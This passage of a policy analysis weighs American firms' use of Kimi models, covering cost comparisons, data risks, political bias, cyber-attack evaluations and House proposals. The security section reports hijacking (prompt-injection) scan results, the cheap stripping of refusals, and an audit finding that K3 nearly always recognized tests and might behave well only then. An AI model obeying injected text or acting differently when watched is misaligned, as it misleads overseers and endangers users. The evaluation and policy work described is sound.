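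An agent's input can cost as much as its output, because the agent normally sends its history back to the model at every turn. K3 took 83 turns per task. If the history grew steadily to 120,000 tokens, it averaged 60,000 tokens per turn, for a total of about 5 million input tokens per task. Those would cost $1.50 at Moonshot's discounted price for recently processed text, but $15 at the full price. A customer who picks a host without that discount could lose the whole saving from using K3.

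Measurements of total cost don't rely on these assumptions. Artificial Analysis published the average cost per task on its Intelligence Index, and Together AI compared K3 with Fable 5 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. DoorDash measured the cost of reviewing a proposed code change with two models, a "scout" that flags suspicious passages and a reviewer that checks them.

| Test | With Kimi | American models only | Saving |
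|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, per task | K3: $0.94 | GPT-5.6 Sol: $1.04 | 10% |
| Intelligence Index, per task | K3: $0.94 | Claude Opus 4.8: $1.80 | 48% |
| DeepSWE, per attempt | K3: $4.65 | Claude Fable 5: $13.41 | 65% |
| DoorDash code review, per change | K2.6 scout, Opus 4.8 reviewer: $2.35 | Sonnet 4.6 scout, Opus 4.8 reviewer: $3.91 | 40% |

Sacks is right when K3 is compared with GPT-5.6 Sol but wrong when it is compared with Fable 5. Fable's output price was 3.3 times K3's and its cost per attempt was 2.9 times K3's, so K3's heavier token use removed only a small part of its price advantage. Together AI makes money by hosting open models, so it had a reason to pick a comparison that flattered K3, but it also reported that Fable was more reliable, solving 58 tasks on all four attempts to K3's 45. These prices date from the summer, and both sides have since released newer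 models.

DoorDash's test is more informative because the company was choosing a tool for its own engineers. Replacing the Claude scout with K2.6 cut the cost by 40%, but the pair found 396 real problems instead of 504, so the cost per problem fell by about a quarter. The best combination was a K2.6 scout with Fable 5 as the reviewer, which found 537 problems for $3.81 per change, only slightly less than the all-Claude system DoorDash had in production. Pairing Kimi with an American model therefore gave DoorDash better results for about the same money. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 is competitive with Fable; Kimi K3 + Fable is SoTA* reports a similar gain from dividing work between the two models, though Fireworks profits from hosting.

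The cheapest options in DoorDash's test were American. GPT-5.5 working alone cost $0.75 per change and found 91 of the 176 most serious problems, compared with 92 for K2.6 paired with Opus 4.8. However, it found 15 of the 40 critical ones, while the Kimi pair found 29. A company that mainly wants to cut costs may save more by simplifying its system than by switching to a Chinese model.

American hosts already include the cost of hosting K3 in their price per token. Most of the hosts on OpenRouter charged the same $3 and $15 as Moonshot, so competition had not lowered the price at launch. Sacks's point applies to companies that run K3 themselves. If a suitable chip rents for $5 an hour, the eight that K3 needs cost about $29,000 a month. The same money would buy nearly 9,000 long tasks from a host, at $3.30 per task for output and discounted input. A company with fewer than about 290 such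 tasks a day would do better to use a host, unless it needs to keep its data on its own machines.

Building on an older Kimi model can save much more. Cursor charges $2.50 per million output tokens for the standard version of Composer 2.5, a sixth of K3's price and a twentieth of Fable's. Cursor could not have built this product from Claude or GPT-5 because it could not download them, and relying on either would have tied it to a company that sells a rival coding tool. Even the House chairmen accept such reasons as legitimate. Their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), lists customization and less reliance on a few proprietary suppliers alongside lower costs.

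Customization also makes a model harder to replace. DoorDash told the committees that it could switch most of its uses of Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months. Cursor would have to repeat its training on a new base model, and according to Robinson, that training took three times as much computing power as training Kimi K2.5 did.

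## Whether relying on Kimi is a security risk, and what Washington should do

People who call Kimi a security risk may mean any of five things. User data could reach China, the model could repeat Communist Party positions, it could contain hidden flaws or write unsafe code, attackers could use it, or American companies could come to depend on a supplier they don't control. Running Kimi on American servers nearly removes the risk to data and makes companies less dependent on the supplier, but it does little about the other three risks.

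### User data and political bias

Anyone who uses Moonshot's own app or paid service sends their prompts to a Beijing company. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) described the danger in a 24 July 2026 order against DeepSeek, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). DHS said that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the intelligence services wide access to private companies' infrastructure, and that prompts from government staff or vendors "could produce actionable intelligence". DHS was writing about DeepSeek, but its point about Chinese law also applies to Moonshot.

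A company that runs its own copy of Kimi avoids this problem. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* makes the same point about open-weight models in general. The weights cannot send data anywhere by themselves. Data could still leak if the company lets the model send email or browse the web and someone tricks it into misusing those tools, and keeping the model in America does not prevent that.

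The downloadable model itself is politically biased. When CAISI questioned K2 Thinking in four languages, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and close to zero in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, K2 Thinking was about as censored as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

The bias would mainly harm people who use a Kimi-based product in Chinese to learn about politics or history, and who may not know it is built on Kimi. A developer can train some of the bias away, but has to look for it first. The bias hardly matters for DoorDash's code reviews, which are presumably in English, unless it also affects the code.

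### Hidden flaws and unsafe code

As evidence of a security risk, the House chairmen cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Bot Mutiny does not name the models, so the finding as reported is not evidence about Kimi.

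A model can also write unsafe code without any political trigger. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on programming tasks, but did not test Kimi. DeepSeek's code was secure in 37 of 75 ordinary cases, the worst result of the four. The flaws look more like the result of weak training than sabotage, and a company can catch many of them by reviewing the code, as it should with any model.

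Researchers have tested Kimi for hijacking, in which a model obeys an attacker's instructions contained in text it reads. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records an automated scan of K2 Instruct 0905, a 2025 version of K2. The model resisted 98 of 256 attempts in one test and only 38 of 256 in another that used longer prompts. The American company Together AI was hosting the model, so hosting it in America did not prevent these failures. The entries don't give an American model's score for comparison, and Kimi has changed a great deal since.

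Hijacking is probably the most worrying flaw for a company like Cursor, because a coding agent reads files written by strangers and can run commands. CAISI included hijacking in its full assessment of GLM-5.2, the Chinese model from Zhipu, and found it potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI's joint test of K3 with UK AISI covered only cyberattack skills, not hijacking.

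Deliberate sabotage is harder to rule out. DHS says DeepSeek's models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which is a possibility and not a finding. A small audit of K3 by Anzen Research suggests that a clean test result would not settle the matter, because K3 almost always recognized that it was being tested and such a model could behave well only during tests. Some results also differed several-fold between two set-ups, partly because a provider's filters affected the answers. A company that tests Kimi through Moonshot's service may therefore learn little about the copy it downloads.

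### What attackers could do with K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. The leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

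The two institutes also had K3 attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, a job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten runs, while the two most reliable American models finished six and seven times. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

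One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if the true rate is 10%, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path to the goal deliberately built in. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

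The comparison with American models needs care because the institutes ran few tests and switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers of Anthropic or OpenAI get the models with safeguards on, so an attacker without special access may find a weaker model that attempts the task more useful than a stronger one that refuses.

Safeguards on an open-weight model are also easy to remove. The chairmen cite an estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny. That estimate is not for Kimi, and K3's safeguards would hardly need removing for use in cyberattacks. By September, Zhipu's model had replaced K3 as the most dangerous open-weight model for cyberattacks. NIST called it the most cyber-capable released to date, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

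UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Defenders therefore have roughly four to seven months to prepare before anyone can use similarly skilled models without safeguards. The comparison did not include Kimi, but K3 later beat GLM-5.2 on both tests they shared. The chairmen point to a possible early case in South Korea, where an attacker reportedly broke into several large banks this autumn using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

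American companies don't add to this risk by using Kimi. An attacker can download K3 and run it in any country, whether or not DoorDash uses it. American hosts can watch for abuse and ban customers, but only on their own machines.

### Dependence and the Huawei comparison

Moonshot has already tightened its terms once, when K3's licence required large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement. The House Homeland Security Committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, though Moonshot had still published K3.1 Pro's weights by early November. The committee also says Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support, so today's prices may not last.

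A company that lost access to new versions of a model would have months to find a replacement because it could keep using the copy it already had, though its product might fall behind competitors' in the meantime. DoorDash estimates that replacing a deeply embedded model could take up to six months. That delay would be tolerable in a commercial dispute, but much less so if someone found a serious flaw in the model and DoorDash had to stop using it at once.

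Huawei's customers were in a weaker position, because a supplier can use each update to a telephone network to add something harmful or withhold something necessary. Replacing radios also requires sending crews to towers, whereas companies change models regularly and could often drop Kimi at the next upgrade.

A model is worse than a radio in two ways, though. Customers may not know that they are using it, as Cursor's customers did not when Composer 2 came out. And nobody can inspect 2.8 trillion parameters and predict what the model will do in every situation.

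The comparison fits Moonshot's own paid service better than it fits Kimi running on an American server, because through its own service Moonshot sees the data, can change the model overnight and can cut off a customer. The chairmen's point about timing applies in both cases, since it's easier to find out where Kimi is in use now than after a few more years of adoption.

### The law today

American companies can legally use Kimi. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 Washington had issued no general ban on these models and had put no developer on the Commerce Department's Entity List over distillation. In the part of the House report it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no allegation that Airbnb, DoorDash or Anysphere had broken a law. Companies could soon have to disclose their use of Chinese models, a requirement the Treasury and the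 White House science office have discussed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

A DHS order requires federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek, but it does not name Moonshot. According to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), it does not bind private businesses or individuals. A December 2025 law deals separately with DeepSeek in national security systems. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek, though agencies can ask for exceptions. If DHS issued the same order against Moonshot, agencies would have to remove Composer 2, which is built on Kimi, or ask for an exception, even though its developer and host are both American companies.

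Moolenaar wants to go further with the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal systems from using any model from a foreign adversary. Agencies could still use such a model with approval from Congress and the White House budget office, according to MeriTalk. Congress had not passed the bill when Moolenaar promoted it in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Several states had banned DeepSeek from government devices by June 2025, SecurityWeek reported, but those bans don't stop companies in those states from running Kimi.

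### What the chairmen propose

The House report makes 12 recommendations. The main ones address quite different risks:

| Proposal | Risk it would reduce | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| An American open-weight program | Dependence, political bias | Misuse by attackers |
| A standard for recording a model's origin, and an AI "bill of materials" for products | Hidden flaws and dependence, by showing where Kimi is | The flaws themselves |
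| A bar on federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers | Data leaks and flaws in government | Most private use |
| A bar on high-risk functions in critical infrastructure | Flaws and dependence where a failure would do most harm | Other private use |
| Systematic testing of Chinese models | Hidden flaws, political bias | Dependence |
| Sharing threat information and strengthening defenses | Misuse by attackers | The models' availability |
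| Penalties for illicit distillation | None directly, though they might slow new models | Models already published |

Testing is the policy with the strongest case. CAISI's two published tests of Kimi cost American companies nothing and gave both sides numbers to use instead of speculation. The obvious next step is to test the downloaded version of K3.1 Pro, which American companies would run, for hijacking and for unsafe code after political prompts. Mark MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would require safety testing for every model, Chinese or not. That makes sense for hijacking and unsafe code, which affect American models too. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also rejects both a ban and inaction, and would add standards and some restrictions.

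With records of origin, Cursor's customers would have known about its use of Kimi from the first day. Such records would cost little for a company that downloads a model, but they are harder to define for one that only trains on a model's outputs, as Thinking Machines did with K2.5. Someone would have to decide whether those outputs count as a Chinese component, and a rule that counted them could require labels on a large number of American models.

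The bans on government and infrastructure use are reasonable because a hidden flaw in those systems could do far more damage than one in a food delivery app, and few of these users urgently need Kimi. The bans are precautions and are not based on any finding of sabotage in Kimi. The data argument that DHS made against DeepSeek would justify banning Moonshot's service, but not a copy of Kimi that an agency runs itself.

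Penalties for distillation are meant to protect American developers' work, not Kimi's users. A draft bill by Representative Bill Huizenga would have the government identify Chinese and Russian offenders and consider sanctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Kimi probably depends less on copied outputs than on chips, so the penalties would slow Moonshot less than the chip rules do. They also wouldn't apply to American companies that sell training data to Chinese developers, a trade that Forbes put at about $500 million a year. Developers can also limit distillation themselves. Anthropic now stops users from altering a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning, according to Zhou.

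### Whether to ban private use

Some officials have wanted to go beyond the chairmen's list. In July the administration was considering security warnings, procurement limits and other pressure to discourage companies from using Chinese models, and the Commerce Department had considered using the Entity List the year before. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) says a listing would effectively block American access without a licence, but that is doubtful, because Zhipu is already on the list and anyone can still download its newest model. The list mainly controls what Americans supply to a company, though a listing would probably scare away many of Moonshot's customers.

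Opponents of a ban usually argue that nobody can recall downloaded weights. That argument is decisive for misuse, because criminals would keep their copies, but weak for the other risks, because companies with legal departments, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, would comply. A ban on private use would therefore reduce dependence on Kimi and exposure to hidden flaws, but DoorDash would lose an inexpensive model for the preliminary work in its code reviews, and Cursor would have to rebuild its main product.

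The case for light regulation, which Sacks and Lutnick favor, is strongest against a ban. Companies that run Kimi on American servers have already dealt with the data risk, and a ban would take a cheap tool from them without taking it from attackers. The case is weaker against requiring testing and records of origin, which would hardly slow American developers. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies doubts that companies will be careful without rules, and says they will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money (Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The three companies in the House investigation offer mixed evidence. Airbnb and Cursor kept their data with American hosts without any rule requiring it, but Cursor did not tell its customers what they were using.

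The Chinese reply overlaps with Sacks's. Li Yong is right that American companies can address the data concern by hosting the models themselves, but that doesn't resolve the concerns about bias, flaws or the next version. According to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), Chinese experts also say that restrictions would expose American weaknesses without stopping China's progress. They are probably right that a ban on American use would not stop Moonshot, which has customers elsewhere. China's Commerce Ministry has promised "all necessary measures" in response to sanctions, according to Global Times, so American companies that do business in China could also be harmed.

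A good American open-weight model would make much of this argument unnecessary, because companies would have less reason to choose Kimi. The best one ranked tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, according to Bot Mutiny. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). But attackers could download an American model as easily as K3, and its developer could not take it back. An American model that matched the best Chinese ones would therefore need, before its release, the same tests of cyber skills that UK AISI and CAISI ran on Kimi.
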